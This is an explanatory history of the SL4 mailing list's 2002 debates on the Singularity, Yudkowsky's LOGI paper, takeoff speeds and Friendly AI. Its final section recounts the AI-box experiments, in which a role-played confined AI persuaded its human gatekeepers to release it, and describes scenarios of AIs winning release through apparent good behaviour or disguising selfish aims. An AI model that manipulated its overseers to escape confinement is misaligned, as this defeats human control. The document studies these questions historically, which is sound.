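# The SL4 mailing list in 2002: general intelligence, the AI-box experiments and Friendly AI

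## What was SL4, and what did its members take for granted in 2002?

SL4 was an email list for discussing how someone might build superhuman artificial intelligence, how fast it would improve, and how to make it safe. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on AI who was then twenty, started it in February 2000. The name is short for "Shock Level 4", the top of his scale for ranking ideas about the future by how much they unsettle people. Members had early versions of some arguments that later became familiar in AI safety, including one over whether anyone could keep a superhuman AI locked up.

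Issa Rice's *Timeline of the rationality community* dates the first message to 6 February 2000. The list was running by 12 March 2000 at the latest, because a reply by Greg A (2000), *Re: washington post article*, contains a message sent that day to the list's address at the mailing-list host OneList. By October 2000 the list had moved to a domain where Yudkowsky also kept his essays, and by October 2002 it had its own domain. The list was five months older than the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence (SIAI), the non-profit that employed Yudkowsky and later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Yudkowsky signed his messages as the institute's research fellow, and its director, Brian Atkins, followed the list and forwarded posts from it elsewhere.

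SL4's parent was the Extropians list, the forum of the Extropy Institute, whose members wanted to use technology to overcome the limits of human biology. In *My Recollection of How This All Got Started*, a former subscriber describes SL4 as a split from that list for the most shocking material. Yudkowsky had already tried one offshoot, which he announced in *LIST: Singularitarians* (Yudkowsky, 1999). He restricted it to people working to bring about superhuman intelligence and barred philosophy, ethics and the question of whether a given future was desirable. He sent anyone who wanted those subjects back to the Extropians. SL4 allowed such questions from people who already knew the background. Relations with the Extropians stayed friendly, and the Extropy Institute lent the server for SL4's first live chat in February 2002.

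A copy of the SL4 archive survives on the website of Wei Dai, a cryptographer who took part in both SL4 and the Extropians list. Copies of the Extropians archive survive separately, and *An interactive version of the extropians mailing list* (2026) introduced a searchable one. The Extropians messages are relevant here because Yudkowsky often carried on the same argument on both lists. The following account draws on only some of the messages from these archives, so if an objection doesn't appear in it, that is weak evidence that nobody raised it.

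### The shock levels

Yudkowsky (1998) set out the scale in *Re: Gingrich, Moynihan step down*, a message to the Extropians, during an argument about American politicians. The scale ranked "the ideas you can contemplate without flinching".

| Level | Ideas a person at this level takes calmly | Typical holder |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Virtual reality, the technology in *Wired* magazine | Technology enthusiasts |
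| 2 | Medical immortality, interplanetary exploration, alien cultures | The average science-fiction fan |
| 3 | Nanotechnology, human-equivalent AI, copying a mind into a computer | The average Extropian |
| 4 | The Singularity, complete redesign of the mind, intelligence far beyond human | "Singularitarians" |

The scale came with a practical rule that nobody can introduce a person to an idea more than one level above that person's own. Someone who still worries about virtual reality can listen to a case for medical immortality, but a case for nanotechnology will frighten them, even if they believe it. The levels therefore measured composure rather than knowledge or enthusiasm. Yudkowsky said that his younger self did not qualify for level 4 because he had been too excited. Two years later, in *Re: META: How many Transhumanist Moms and Dads?* (Yudkowsky, 2000), he conceded that almost everyone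 was using the levels to describe what fascinated them.

Naming the list after level 4 of the scale implied that it was not the place to argue about whether superhuman AI was possible. The moderation followed the same principle. In *SL4 chat on Sat 5:30PM EST*, Yudkowsky (2002) explained that SL4 was a "topic focus" list rather than a "free speech" list, with advanced topics preferred over "rehashing the basics".

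This made detailed argument possible, but a list that screened out people at lower shock levels had few members likely to question whether level 4 was the best-informed position. *Shock Levels are Point Estimates*, a later critique, notes that people's shock levels tend to rise as they read and think. A rational forecaster should not be able to predict the direction of their own future revisions, so a steady rise suggests an error. The critique attributes this error to the habit of picturing only the single likeliest future, which includes every technology that seems more than 50 per cent probable and leaves out the rest. The objection counts against treating level 4 as the best-informed position, but not against using the scale to measure composure. When the Foresight Institute publicised the scale in *Yudkowsky's Scale of Future Shock Levels*, it added that it was not endorsing any level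 as correct.

### Shared premises and open disputes

Members took it for granted that greater-than-human intelligence was achievable, probably within decades, and that it would matter more than anything else in prospect. They called its arrival the Singularity, a word with several competing senses. Yudkowsky (2001), in *Re: What is the singularity?*, traced the word to the novelist Vernor Vinge, who had argued that writers cannot predict a world run by minds smarter than their own. Others used it for a point at which some graph of progress rises towards infinity. Yudkowsky thought this a confusion, though he admitted having half-seriously entertained a version of it. If computing speed doubles every two years, and AIs running on those computers take over the research, the first doubling takes two years, the next takes one, and the following two take six months and three months. The series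 adds up to four years, within which the number of doublings has no limit. The sum is correct, but it assumes that only thinking speed limits research, and that building factories and waiting for experiments add no time.

An AI that drives such a process by repeatedly improving its own design is a *seed AI*. In a *hard takeoff*, it goes from roughly human to far superhuman ability before people can respond. A *soft takeoff* is gradual enough for them to intervene. A 1996 essay by Dan Clemmensen, which Damien Broderick (2002) reposted to SL4 that January in *Paths to the Singularity*, illustrates the speeds people had in mind. Clemmensen expected the first superhuman system to rewrite its software and absorb the internet's computers "within a few hours at most". It would then buy companies and order new machine tools, which would take a planner of human ability up to three weeks. He thought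 a partnership between people and software would start the process before a pure AI could, because it needed no breakthrough in understanding the mind. The contemporary *Singularitarian FAQ* gave 2005 to 2010 as the earliest forecasts for a hard takeoff, but none occurred in those years.

Ben Goertzel disagreed with Yudkowsky about how fast an AI would become more intelligent. He had been chief technology officer of the AI company Webmind, and in 2002 he and several colleagues were building a new system, Novamente. He pictured an AI that grew more intelligent slowly while taking part in an ordinary human economy. In *Re: 'friendly AI' research* (2000), Yudkowsky hoped to talk him out of this or, failing that, to persuade him that designers should prepare for the faster case anyway. The second argument was stronger, because it holds even for someone who thinks a hard takeoff is unlikely, so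 long as being wrong would be disastrous.

The preparation he had in mind was *Friendly AI*, his term for an AI whose goals are benevolent towards humans. Yudkowsky's *Creating Friendly AI* (2001) sets out the theory at book length, with a glossary of more than forty pages. A *supergoal* is something the AI pursues for its own sake, and a *subgoal* is something it pursues only because it serves another goal. At a meeting in 2000, Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, suggested that an AI told to solve the Goldbach conjecture, an old problem about prime numbers, might kill everyone to stop them interfering. Yudkowsky dismissed this as a subgoal overriding a supergoal. In a Friendly AI, solving the conjecture would be a subgoal of helping people, so killing them to solve it would defeat the purpose. This answers Minsky only if the builders have given the AI the right supergoal,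 and his example still applies if they have not.

Clemmensen was on the list's side of the argument, but he thought it futile to delay a superhuman mind in order to design a good one, because it would turn out good or bad whatever its makers did. Yet he warned in the same essay that racist or fascist collaborators might make the early system behave strangely until it "outgrows" their ideas. He and Yudkowsky therefore disagreed about whether a mind that rewrites itself outgrows its original goals. Yudkowsky argued that a Friendly supergoal would preserve itself. He was also impatient with the fatalism of the inventor Ray Kurzweil, the best-known forecaster of the Singularity. In *How Kurzweil lost the Singularity*, Yudkowsky (2002) complained that Kurzweil cared about predicting the event and had no notion of influencing it. Goertzel had defended Kurzweil for helping the public to understand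 what was coming.

Goertzel worried more about malicious people using AI than about AI turning malicious by itself, he wrote in a post that Brian Atkins forwarded from SL4 (*Re: Pointless Re: Eugene's nuclear threat*, 2000). His reason was that software that grows up serving users has no history of predators and prey. But he thought that one selfish newcomer to a society of compassionate programs would have an advantage, and that others would copy it until the compassion disappeared. The only remedy he could find was for the compassionate programs to refuse to deal with selfish ones, but the selfish ones would then learn to disguise themselves.

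Three other people appear in the debates of 2002. Bill Hibbard, of the Space Science and Engineering Center in Madison, Wisconsin, wanted machines to learn their behaviour by reinforcement, with human happiness as the reward. In *Re: New Singularity-relevant book* (Hibbard, 2002), he said he did not subscribe to SL4 and asked Goertzel to forward his reply. Nathan Russell was the gatekeeper in the first AI-box experiment, a role-play in which Yudkowsky, as a confined AI, tried to persuade the gatekeeper to let him out. David McFadzean was the gatekeeper in the second.

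### Singularity Fun Theory

Once people had agreed on the premises, they could discuss further questions. For example, in *Singularity Fun Theory*, an essay dated 25 January 2002, Yudkowsky (2002) assumed that minds would become superhuman, live indefinitely and be able to rewrite themselves at will, and asked whether they would get bored.

The worry has some merit, because novelty is a large part of fun and a cleverer mind, which generalises better, uses it up faster. A person who has solved the ordinary Rubik's Cube may find a four-dimensional version wholly new, while a superhuman mind would see the same problem again. A mind that could inspect its own workings might also find only mechanical repetition at the lowest level.

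Yudkowsky replied to the last point that such a mind should exempt its lowest level from boredom. He argued that watching every elementary operation would require many more operations, so a sensible design would rarely do it, and that the human visual cortex does not tire of processing images. On novelty, he argued that the stock of problems grows with the mind. Humans find tedious what would occupy an ape for years, but they have gained a larger set of problems that no ape could understand. He took this as a sign that available fun grows exponentially as intelligence grows linearly. The common fear was that each further step in fun would require exponentially more computation.

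He admitted that he could not prove it. The number of problems that can be written down grows exponentially with the length of the description, because each added binary digit doubles it. But a good enough generaliser would treat the two Rubik's puzzles as one problem, even though their descriptions differ. The claim depends on how many kinds of problem remain distinct after generalising, and his only evidence on that was the comparison between apes and humans.

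Phil Osborn proposed on the Extropians list that pleasure might stay fresh if its growth accelerated, the acceleration grew too, and so on without end. Yudkowsky (2002), in *Re: The Quest for the Purpose of Life*, pointed out that an exponential curve already meets that condition, and that a mind would learn to predict it as easily as any other curve. Keeping the running total of pleasure surprising would take something like the busy beaver function, the largest number of marks that a simple computer with a given number of internal states can print before halting. Its first four values are 1, 4, 6 and 13, the fifth is at least 4,098, and no program can compute it in general. Yudkowsky preferred to exempt the running total from boredom as well. He also granted that a mind must eventually exhaust any finite space of fun. Endless fun therefore needs endless growth in intelligence, and he does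 not say there where the computing power would come from.

The other half of Yudkowsky's proposal concerned emotion, because abstract puzzles without feeling would not hold anyone's interest for a million years. His model was eating, where pleasure comes from smell, taste and chewing rather than in one burst proportional to the calories. He suggested connecting similar drives to hard problems, with rewards for solving the parts as well as the whole, and to increasingly complex social games. He considered stimulating the pleasure centre directly the worst option.

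Yudkowsky did not think fun required danger. He thought emotions tied to personal risk could disappear along with the risks, and he saw no loss in a life without any fear of snakes. Altruism was harder for him to account for, since nobody in a safe world would need rescuing. His best suggestion was that people might play games in which they helped each other reach goals they cared about and could not reach alone, though failure might have to cause some real unhappiness for the help to count. Goertzel had suggested that emotions were charming partly because people could not control them. Yudkowsky proposed altering the mind so that a feeling would no longer seem fake to someone who knew they could control it.

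As with boredom, his answer was to remove the reaction that spoils the fun. He probably considered it self-delusion to edit someone's emotions so that they care desperately about saving a character they know to be a puppet. But he gave no rule for telling an acceptable edit from a delusive one, and without such a rule it is hard to say how his proposal differs from a subtler kind of direct stimulation. He was also inconsistent about how much he was claiming. He began by offering a sufficient condition for endless fun, called it "necessary and sufficient" halfway through, and ended by saying only that the problem had at least one solution humans could understand, which is the only one of these claims his argument supports.

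Rafal Smigrodzki (2002) replied two days later on the Extropians list, in *RE: Singularity Fun Theory*. He doubted that the universe could ever be reliably safe, because a more complex being has more ways to break down. He added that altruism exists because it helped our ancestors survive, so its value in a world without danger was questionable. If he was right about the danger, there would never be a shortage of people to rescue. His evolutionary point explains why humans came to prize altruism, but doesn't settle whether they would be right to keep prizing it.

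Yudkowsky kept using the essay for a while. That May, when someone on the Extropians list asked what a mind would do after putting every available atom to use, he answered "You have fun" and linked to the essay. He later replaced it with a longer series, the Fun Theory Sequence, on Less Wrong, the community blog he started in 2009.

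## What did "Levels of Organization in General Intelligence" claim, and did it support a fast takeoff?

On 7 April 2002, ten weeks after *Singularity Fun Theory*, which took superhuman minds for granted, Yudkowsky told SL4 that he had put online a draft paper on how someone might build one. In *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence* (Yudkowsky, 2002), he set out a theory of what general intelligence consists of, then considered what would happen once a machine with general intelligence could redesign itself. He wrote the paper as a chapter for a book that Goertzel was editing with Cassio Pennachin. It is usually abbreviated as LOGI, although early SL4 messages use DGI, after "deliberative general intelligence", his name for the theory.

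The argument about takeoff is largely independent of the theory of intelligence. It assumes only that somebody has built a general intelligence by some method, so it could be right even if the theory is wrong.

### Why one principle would not be enough

Yudkowsky blamed much of AI's poor record on "physics envy", the hope that a single principle such as logic, parallelism or evolution would explain intelligence as a few equations explain the motion of bodies. He thought intelligence came from many specialised subsystems that depend on one another, as organs do. The heart, for example, supplies the other organs with oxygen, so losing it kills a person rather than slightly impairing them.

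Yudkowsky drew a related lesson from evolution. If the genes for the retina, lens, cornea, iris and optic nerve each occurred independently in a fifth of the population, only one person in 3,125 would be born with a complete eye. Complex organs can evolve only if nearly everyone shares the genes for them, and the same should hold for the machinery of thought. He concluded that AI researchers should study this shared design and ignore the small differences that make one person cleverer than another.

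Yudkowsky's main diagnosis was that AI researchers programmed the visible surface of thought and left out the layers underneath. As an analogy, he imagined engineers who want a machine to add but do not know how a processor does it, so they enter facts one at a time, such as "twenty-one and sixteen make thirty-seven". The full table for 32-bit numbers needs eighteen billion billion entries, and the engineers soon have a "common-sense problem" for addition, which they blame on slow computers. Yudkowsky admitted that the analogy was somewhat unfair and did not prove that real AI projects had failed for this reason. It explains why he distrusted programs in which the word "hamburger" was only a token linked to other tokens, with nothing that could recognise a hamburger.

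### The five levels

LOGI divides a mind into five levels, each of which needs the one below it.

| Level | What it contains | Where its content comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Code | Programs and data structures; in humans, neurons | Programmers, or evolution |
| Sensory modalities | Senses, which pick out features and can also produce mental images | Mostly built in |
| Concepts | Reusable categories such as "red" | Learned from experience |
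| Thoughts | Combinations of concepts that change a mental image | Invented for the moment |
| Deliberation | Sequences of thoughts that explain, predict, plan or design | Patterns among thoughts |

In one example, Yudkowsky describes how an AI with no built-in ability to count might learn the idea of five. The lowest level is the code for a simulated world of billiard balls and for the AI itself. Programmers then give the AI a sense that detects balls, groups and movements in that world, but not numbers.

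At the concept level, the AI learns the concept of five from simpler ones. By putting pegs in holes, it learns that objects do not vanish, that one peg cannot fill two holes, and that a leftover peg or hole spoils the match. From these lessons it forms the idea of one-to-one matching. The AI then plays a game in which it repeatedly chooses among groups of balls, and the correct choice is always the group of five. When it notices that the correct groups all match one another, it keeps one as a standard example. To test a new group, it recalls the example and pairs its members with those of the new group. If nothing is left over on either side, the new group has five members.

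A thought applies the concept to the current scene, for example by identifying a group as a five. Many other thoughts are possible, but Yudkowsky expected the AI to attend to the useful ones because they bear on an open question, here which group is the right one. Deliberation links such thoughts. The AI guesses the rule, chooses a group, steers its own ball to the button beside that group, and revises the guess if it was wrong. Ten correct choices in a row count as success.

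The AI might also pass for the wrong reason. If it takes about the same time to process each ball, it could learn to pick "things-it-takes-about-20-milliseconds-to-understand". Yudkowsky noted that psychologists had made a similar mistake when they thought infants were responding to the number of objects in a picture rather than the total length of the objects' outlines.

A programmer could avoid all this by installing a counter. Yudkowsky's objection was that a counter for balls cannot count groups of balls, or the AI's own thoughts, unless the programmer foresaw the need. A concept made of parts is easier to adapt. If the AI permits leftovers in the new group, "five" becomes "at least five", and if it permits them in the standard example, "at most five". (The paper has these two the wrong way round.)

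The example explains what the AI must learn much more clearly than how to program it. The AI must be able to form a concept from experience with a reasonable amount of computation, then use it to recognise things and alter mental images, and combine it with other concepts. Yudkowsky called meeting all these requirements together the fundamental challenge. The method he described in most detail handles only simple concepts such as "red", where the examples cluster around one value of one feature. He acknowledged that his account was "descriptive" rather than "constructive", so LOGI was closer to a list of requirements than to a design.

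### What SL4 made of it

The next day Ben Houston (2002), a fourth-year student of cognitive science and neuroscience at Carleton University in Ottawa, sent the list his comments, mostly about the brain. Yudkowsky had written that human thinking is parallel at the lower levels but serial overall. Houston thought it was parallel at every level, apart from a few bottlenecks such as speech. Yudkowsky had also warned that parallel software would be one of the hardest parts of building an AI. Houston replied that pharmacologists were already running parallel programs on special-purpose machines that cost less than a million dollars. But he added that this was cheap only once the algorithm was settled, which it would not be for the designers of a new kind of mind.

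Houston's corrections on speed were more technical. LOGI puts the limit for neurons at about 200 signals a second. Houston thought this was nearer the median, since some neurons fire about 1,000 times a second. Yudkowsky had suggested that a signal could in theory cross the brain in roughly one tick of the brain's clock, and Houston estimated at least five. Neither correction weakens the argument about takeoff much. A chip that performs two billion steps a second is still two million times faster than a neuron that fires 1,000 times a second. Houston's point about chemistry could matter more. He thought molecular processes inside each cell might carry as much information as its firing. If so, LOGI's estimate of the brain's computing power, which counts signals between neurons, is too low, and matching a brain would take more hardware than Yudkowsky supposed.

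Houston also asked why the section on thoughts never mentioned working memory, which is what a person holds in mind during a task. He thought Yudkowsky had described its two standard parts, one for speech sounds and one for images, without naming them. The omission was a gap in the scholarship, but the match was, if anything, a point in the theory's favour. Houston was more critical about the nerve fibres that run back from the visual cortex towards the eye. Yudkowsky's theory needs these fibres to produce mental images, and he had written that they had no standard explanation. Houston pointed to a collection of papers connecting them with the control of contrast. The fibres could do both jobs, but their existence would then be weaker evidence for the theory.

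Goertzel disagreed about the meaning of general intelligence. LOGI distinguishes a *generic* method, which someone can apply to any problem, from a *general* intelligence, which can solve a wide range of them. It counts evolution and neural networks as generic. Goertzel replied that any all-purpose search, including evolution, has "a kind of 'general intelligence'" and merely uses too many resources.

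On 14 April, in *Patterns and intelligence*, Yudkowsky (2002) traced the dispute to two definitions of a pattern. Goertzel counted Y as a pattern in X if Y resembles X and is simpler, meaning that a smaller program can produce it. Yudkowsky required Y to be a useful approximation to X and to take less computation. He did not trust resemblance by itself, because two programs may generate the same series of numbers by different methods and look nothing alike, while a copy of one with a single instruction deleted looks almost identical and may be useless.

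He illustrated the difference with the chess champion Garry Kasparov and IBM's computer Deep Blue, which were about equally strong. He said Kasparov considered 1.8 moves a second and Deep Blue two billion. (The usual figure for Deep Blue is 200 million positions, which doesn't change the argument.) Deep Blue has the stronger pattern by Goertzel's definition because its method is far simpler, but Kasparov has the stronger one by Yudkowsky's because his knowledge lets him search far fewer moves.

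The disagreement was partly about words, since both men agreed that evolution can be applied to almost anything and is terribly wasteful. But it also mattered in practice, because if waste is the only thing wrong with a generic method, a project can make progress by adding computing power. Yudkowsky thought that what was missing was design. The subject came up again in June, in an offshoot of an SL4 thread called "How hard a Singularity?". When asked which algorithms would let an AI absorb habits of thought from people, Goertzel (2002), in *RE: Seed AI*, answered that Novamente's "generic 'schema learning' mechanisms" would do it with suitable settings.

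### The case for a fast takeoff

In the last part of LOGI, on seed AI, Yudkowsky began with the advantages a machine might have over people. It could run simple trains of thought at the speed of its chips, work without boredom, inspect parts of its own thinking that humans can't inspect in theirs, and share memories and skills directly with other machines. It could also have a sense for computer code. He compared human programmers to painters who have no visual cortex and must work one pixel at a time. An AI that could see two versions of a program as the same object from different angles might program better than people before it matched them in other ways.

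An AI could also add hardware. Over about five million years, the prefrontal cortex of human ancestors grew to six times the size expected for a primate. Yudkowsky calculated that computing power, doubling every eighteen months, grows sixfold in 3.9 years. This compares brain tissue with processing power, though, and he granted that intelligence depends more on software. He also listed human advantages, including far more raw computing power than any machine had in 2002 and a long record of working properly.

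The advantage that mattered most for takeoff was self-improvement, which Yudkowsky divided into weak and strong. In weak self-improvement, the improver stays roughly the same. Human culture, for example, has grown faster and faster because knowledge helps people acquire more knowledge, but human brains have hardly changed. In strong self-improvement, each gain also makes the improver better. Yudkowsky did not think this would help much at first. An early AI might tidy small pieces of its own code while its programmers did nearly all the real work, and he warned against expecting an unintelligent program to bootstrap itself into intelligence. He would not promise that progress would be exponential.

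He wanted to know whether each improvement would reveal enough new ones for the AI to keep improving without its programmers. Otherwise, progress would stop until people stepped in.

He also argued that AI would not stay near the human level for long. Humans are just the first species clever enough to study its own origins, so it would be a remarkable coincidence if the limits of intelligence lay exactly at our level. This is a good argument against expecting AI to stop at the human level, but a weaker one about speed, because an AI could pass through the human range without stopping and still take decades. The human level is also somewhat less arbitrary for AI than he suggested, since a machine that learns from people has much less to copy once it catches up with them.

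Yudkowsky wrote that "we have no idea how fast progress will occur" once self-improvement no longer needs people. LOGI therefore supports the claim that a fast takeoff is possible, but it does not show that one is likely. Yudkowsky had made a bolder prediction that January in *Re: When Singularity?*, where he told the Extropians to expect the Singularity between 2005 and 2020, most likely between 2008 and 2015, but it had not happened by the end of 2020.

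### Doubts about the speed

Goertzel's position in May was close to the cautious passages of LOGI. In an essay on the morality of AI, Goertzel (2002) called a hard takeoff plausible and thought that self-modification should in theory make intelligence grow exponentially. But he saw no way to estimate the exponent, and thought the process might run into unforeseen limits. He reported that people who found the idea plausible gave estimates of its duration ranging from minutes to years. He did accept one argument for speed, which was that any slowing of technical progress by human institutions would matter much less once AIs were doing most of the work.

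Members of the Extropians list raised more specific obstacles. Samantha Atkins, whom Eugen Leitl quotes in *Re: Singularity and AIs* (2002), thought software was improving more slowly than any other relevant technology and would be the main bottleneck. This is a strong objection to forecasts based on faster chips. It applies less to an AI that is already a good programmer, although people would have to write that AI first.

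Robert Bradbury's doubt was about the physical world, where he imagined humanity adapting gradually over a thousand years or so. Leitl (2002), in *Re: Post Singularity Earth*, conceded that there are limits to how fast anything physical can grow, but thought exponential growth would soon look enormous by present standards. He wrote that it would not take many years to build enough in space to dim the Sun. That is still much slower than the scenario a subscriber called Spike described in *Re: singularity logic loop* (2002), in which an AI writes all the remaining software in the last few minutes. An AI might improve its code in minutes but still need years to build anything large.

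### How much harder does each step become?

A simple calculation, which comes from neither side, shows where they disagreed. Suppose each generation of AI doubles the speed of research, and the first takes one year. How long later generations take depends on how much more work each one requires.

| Work needed for each new generation | Time each generation takes | Time for ten generations |
|---|---|---|
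| Stays the same | Half as long as the last | Just under 2 years |
| Doubles | One year | 10 years |
| Triples | 1.5 times as long as the last | About 113 years |

After ten generations, research is 1,024 times as fast in every row. The first row is the kind of shrinking series that Yudkowsky had once half-seriously entertained, and its total never exceeds two years. In the second, the growing difficulty exactly cancels the growing speed. In the third, progress from one generation to the next slows down even though every AI is a better researcher than the one before.

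Both sides accepted that a smarter AI would do research faster, but they disagreed about whether the work required would grow more slowly than the research speed. Yudkowsky found it hard to believe that strong self-improvement would be limited to the pace of weak self-improvement, but LOGI contains no estimate of how the work grows, and Goertzel's unknown exponent left the same question open. The philosopher Nick Bostrom later expressed the issue as a formula, which is the subject of *Superintelligence 6*, a reading guide to his book *Superintelligence*. In the formula, the rate at which intelligence grows equals the effort and skill applied to improving it, divided by how hard the system is to improve. The guide also includes an objection from the writer Kevin Kelly that a faster-thinking AI would soon be waiting for slower processes. In the calculation above, research speed would then stop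 doubling even though the AI's thinking speed kept doubling.

The argument continued for years. In a 2008 debate with Yudkowsky, described in *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, the economist Robin Hanson expected something like the Agricultural or Industrial Revolution. Many people would improve many technologies over decades or centuries, and each invention would make others possible. On this view, there is plenty of positive feedback, but it is spread across a whole economy rather than concentrated in one machine.

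### Yudkowsky's second thoughts

By July 2006 Yudkowsky had lowered his opinion of LOGI. In *Re: strong and weakly self improving processes*, he told SL4 that it was still a decent hypothesis about how human intelligence evolved. But he would no longer explain anything by calling it complex, because saying that intelligence is complex, without saying how, gives no idea what to expect and is no better than calling it magic. He thought it had been "the right mistake to make at the time", because it led him to read widely. His criticism applies to much of LOGI's first part, where he is more convincing on the failure of simple theories than on what should replace them.

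The paper's practical advice has held up less well against later AI. Yudkowsky expected an AI to learn in small artificial worlds and thought conversation with humans might come much later. Large language models, the neural networks behind today's chatbots, learned from huge quantities of human writing and were fluent early on. They also learned to program without a specially designed sense for code. Training a neural network is a generic method in LOGI's terms, and Goertzel's view that such methods mainly lacked resources has held up better than Yudkowsky's view that they lacked the right design. The trained network, however, meets Yudkowsky's own test of generality, because it makes many different problems easier to solve.

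Yudkowsky still defended the distinction between weak and strong self-improvement in the 2006 message, a reply to Eric Baum, author of *What Is Thought?*, who saw no real difference between them. Baum argued that people had already improved their own thinking through language and culture, which passed on inventions such as the axiomatic method. Yudkowsky answered that nobody can make their neurons run at 200 million cycles a second instead of 200 by thinking, or move their mind onto a hundred times as much brain. An AI might be able to change its equivalent of the brain itself, whereas culture changes how people use the brain they have.

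Baum also objected that creating intelligence is NP-hard, meaning that no known method avoids an explosive growth in work as the problem gets larger. If each step towards greater intelligence were like that, a self-improving AI would soon be in the bottom row of the table or somewhere worse. Yudkowsky agreed that this puts perfect intelligence out of reach, but he didn't think it rules out improving intelligence. Evolution produced one improvement after another through small changes to what already existed. He argued that if the work had grown explosively, each equal step in intelligence would have taken exponentially more generations than the last, and that the history of human ancestors shows no such pattern.

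Yudkowsky overstated the case when he added that improvements to NP-hard problems "don't add up". Finding the shortest delivery route through many towns is NP-hard, yet a driver can usually shorten a bad route by swapping a few stops at a time. Such gains are easy to find at first and then become scarce. Justin Corwin had suggested to him that evolution's early gains might also have been easy because its early designs were so poor. Yudkowsky replied that the first AI to reach the point where gains became scarce would already have made "an enormous leap" beyond human intelligence. That depends on how many easy gains remain above the human level, and the evolutionary record he relied on ends at that level.

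## What happened in the two AI-box experiments, and what did they show?

An obvious precaution against a fast takeoff is to keep a new AI locked up until its makers trust it. This was usually called an *AI box*, meaning sealed hardware whose only outside link is a conversation with the AI's gatekeepers. Supporters believed that no AI could talk them into releasing it once they had firmly decided not to, but Yudkowsky believed that a superhuman AI could. In 2002 he tested this by playing the AI in two experiments, one with Nathan Russell as gatekeeper and one with David McFadzean, and both men let him out.

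### Earlier arguments about confinement

The proposal to contain an AI was older than SL4. In *Re: Singularity: AI Morality (AI containment)*, Brian Atkins (1998) asked the Extropians to imagine a company that builds a superhuman AI to defeat its rivals. The company keeps the AI in a secure building with no connection to other computers and imposes strict procedures on the staff. Atkins thought this should contain the AI unless it made some wild discovery in physics.

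SL4 subscribers discussed the question in June 2001, in a thread about an "AI jail". One of them, Jimmy Wales, imagined visiting the AI for half an hour, without a key, and threatening to shoot its processor. Carl Feynman replied that keeping an AI locked up for ever is easy, but deciding when to let it out is hard. He imagined an AI that gave its visitors valuable help and never asked for freedom. Grateful visitors, the project's own board or the government might soon demand its release, and nobody outside would know whether its good behaviour was sincere.

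Feynman thought an AI might also control people's minds, but he left that out of his story because some members did not believe it. His argument needs weaker assumptions than Yudkowsky's because the AI only has to be useful. The 2002 trials tested the more contentious claim, that an AI could persuade a single keeper to release it through conversation alone.

### The two trials

Russell played the gatekeeper in March 2002, and McFadzean did in the first week of July. Each talked to Yudkowsky in a private chat channel. Yudkowsky would pay Russell $10 and McFadzean $20 if they kept him in the box. The only rules the players had agreed on were that the conversation would stay secret and that the gatekeeper would listen for at least two hours. Both gatekeepers released him.

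Yudkowsky recalled that the second trial took about four hours, because the AI could keep talking for as long as the gatekeeper was willing to listen. McFadzean could have stopped after the two-hour minimum and collected his $20. By Yudkowsky's later account, McFadzean knew that Russell had given in, thought this proved nothing, and could not imagine anything that even a superhuman AI could say to change his mind. *AI in a box* (Arepo, 2011), a forum post written nine years afterwards, describes Russell as somewhat less certain, saying he thought it only unlikely that he would release the AI.

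*AI-Box Experiments* (Yudkowsky, 2002) announced the results to the Extropians on 6 July and listed seven SL4 messages about the trials, four on the first and three on the second. Searches found none of those messages, though they may survive in an archive. This section therefore lacks the gatekeepers' own words, and most of what follows about the trials comes from Yudkowsky, who won both.

### The protocol

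After the second trial Yudkowsky wrote a set of rules for anyone who wanted to repeat the experiment. The main ones were as follows.

| Rule | Purpose |
|---|---|
| No bribes or threats outside the game, apart from the agreed payment | The AI's player must rely on conversation, as a confined AI would |
| Only a deliberate, voluntary release counts | A trick would not show that an AI can change a mind |
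| The gatekeeper must keep talking for the agreed time and may not demand what the players cannot simulate | The gatekeeper claimed to be able to hear the AI out and still refuse |
| The gatekeeper has the final say in disputes | The AI's player cannot claim a win on a technicality |
| Both players keep the conversation secret | Sceptics cannot read it and decide that they would have resisted |

Inside the story, the AI can promise anything. If the gatekeeper asks for a cure for cancer, the AI's player can reply "here's a cure", and both players then treat it as real. The AI's player can also lie, and decides the result of any test the gatekeeper runs, so testing the AI doesn't help the gatekeeper. But the gatekeeper can refuse to let the AI out for any reason or none, even by dropping out of character, and can win by refusing until the time is up.

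These rules make the AI's task harder than it might be in reality because only a deliberate release counts, even if the gatekeeper accepts something that would obviously let a real AI get loose. They also make it easier because one gatekeeper has the power and the right to release the AI, and may not consult friends or answer to a committee. A real project could require several people to agree. Yudkowsky suggested a committee as a variant for others to try, since he did not have the time himself. A release under the standard rules is evidence about a box with one gatekeeper, which is the weakest kind a careful project would build.

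Yudkowsky wrote that he had voluntarily followed the AI's half of the protocol in both trials. The gatekeeper's half was new, and he wished he had thought of it earlier. Russell and McFadzean had played without it, so apart from the two-hour minimum they were, if anything, freer to be obstructive than later gatekeepers would be.

### The objections of July 2002

Michael Wiik replied the next day that the protocol was ridiculous. He asked what it could prove when the person playing the AI might lie, perhaps even about following the rules. Yudkowsky answered that the AI's player could not cheat alone. Only the gatekeeper could announce a release, so any breach of the rules needed the gatekeeper's consent, and getting that consent "shows something in itself". This answers the worry about one-sided cheating well, but it deals poorly with the possibility of a private deal, since a release obtained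 that way would not show whether argument can overcome a firm decision. Nothing suggests that either gatekeeper made such a deal, but outsiders had only the players' word for it.

Yudkowsky also told Wiik that people kept saying they would build an AI and hold it until it convinced them it was Friendly. When he objected that the AI could take over their minds, they said they could not imagine any words that would persuade them against their will. He wanted to show that they were wrong. This aim is narrower than showing that confinement fails, and it does not address how keepers could recognise a Friendly AI before releasing it.

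Colin Hales doubted that the situation could arise. Hales wrote that an AI that understood its jailer well enough to argue its way out would need to have learned about people by living among them, just as nobody learns the piano by correspondence without a keyboard, fingers or ears. Such an AI would already have been out in the world, and if someone had put a copy of it in a box, the original would still be free.

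Yudkowsky mostly agreed, but he pointed out that people would propose a different box, such as sealing a whole laboratory, or training the AI in the outside world and confining it afterwards. He thought these schemes would not matter if someone could clearly demonstrate that humans cannot keep an AI in. Hales was not persuaded. In a second message he called the scenario a nice game and argued that isolation would teach an AI the lessons of deprivation, producing "an AI worth fearing". He wanted to raise it in the open from the first day and hope that it learned kindness from the people around it, though he accepted that everyone would die if this failed.

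Language models have since undermined Hales's premise, because they learned about people from text rather than by living among them. Their developers can train them first and then test them on isolated machines, which resembles the arrangement Yudkowsky mentioned. Two private games did not clearly show that such schemes are pointless. Hales's plan has the larger practical flaw, because nobody gets a second chance if an AI raised in the open turns out badly, whereas a box at least gives its keepers some time to notice.

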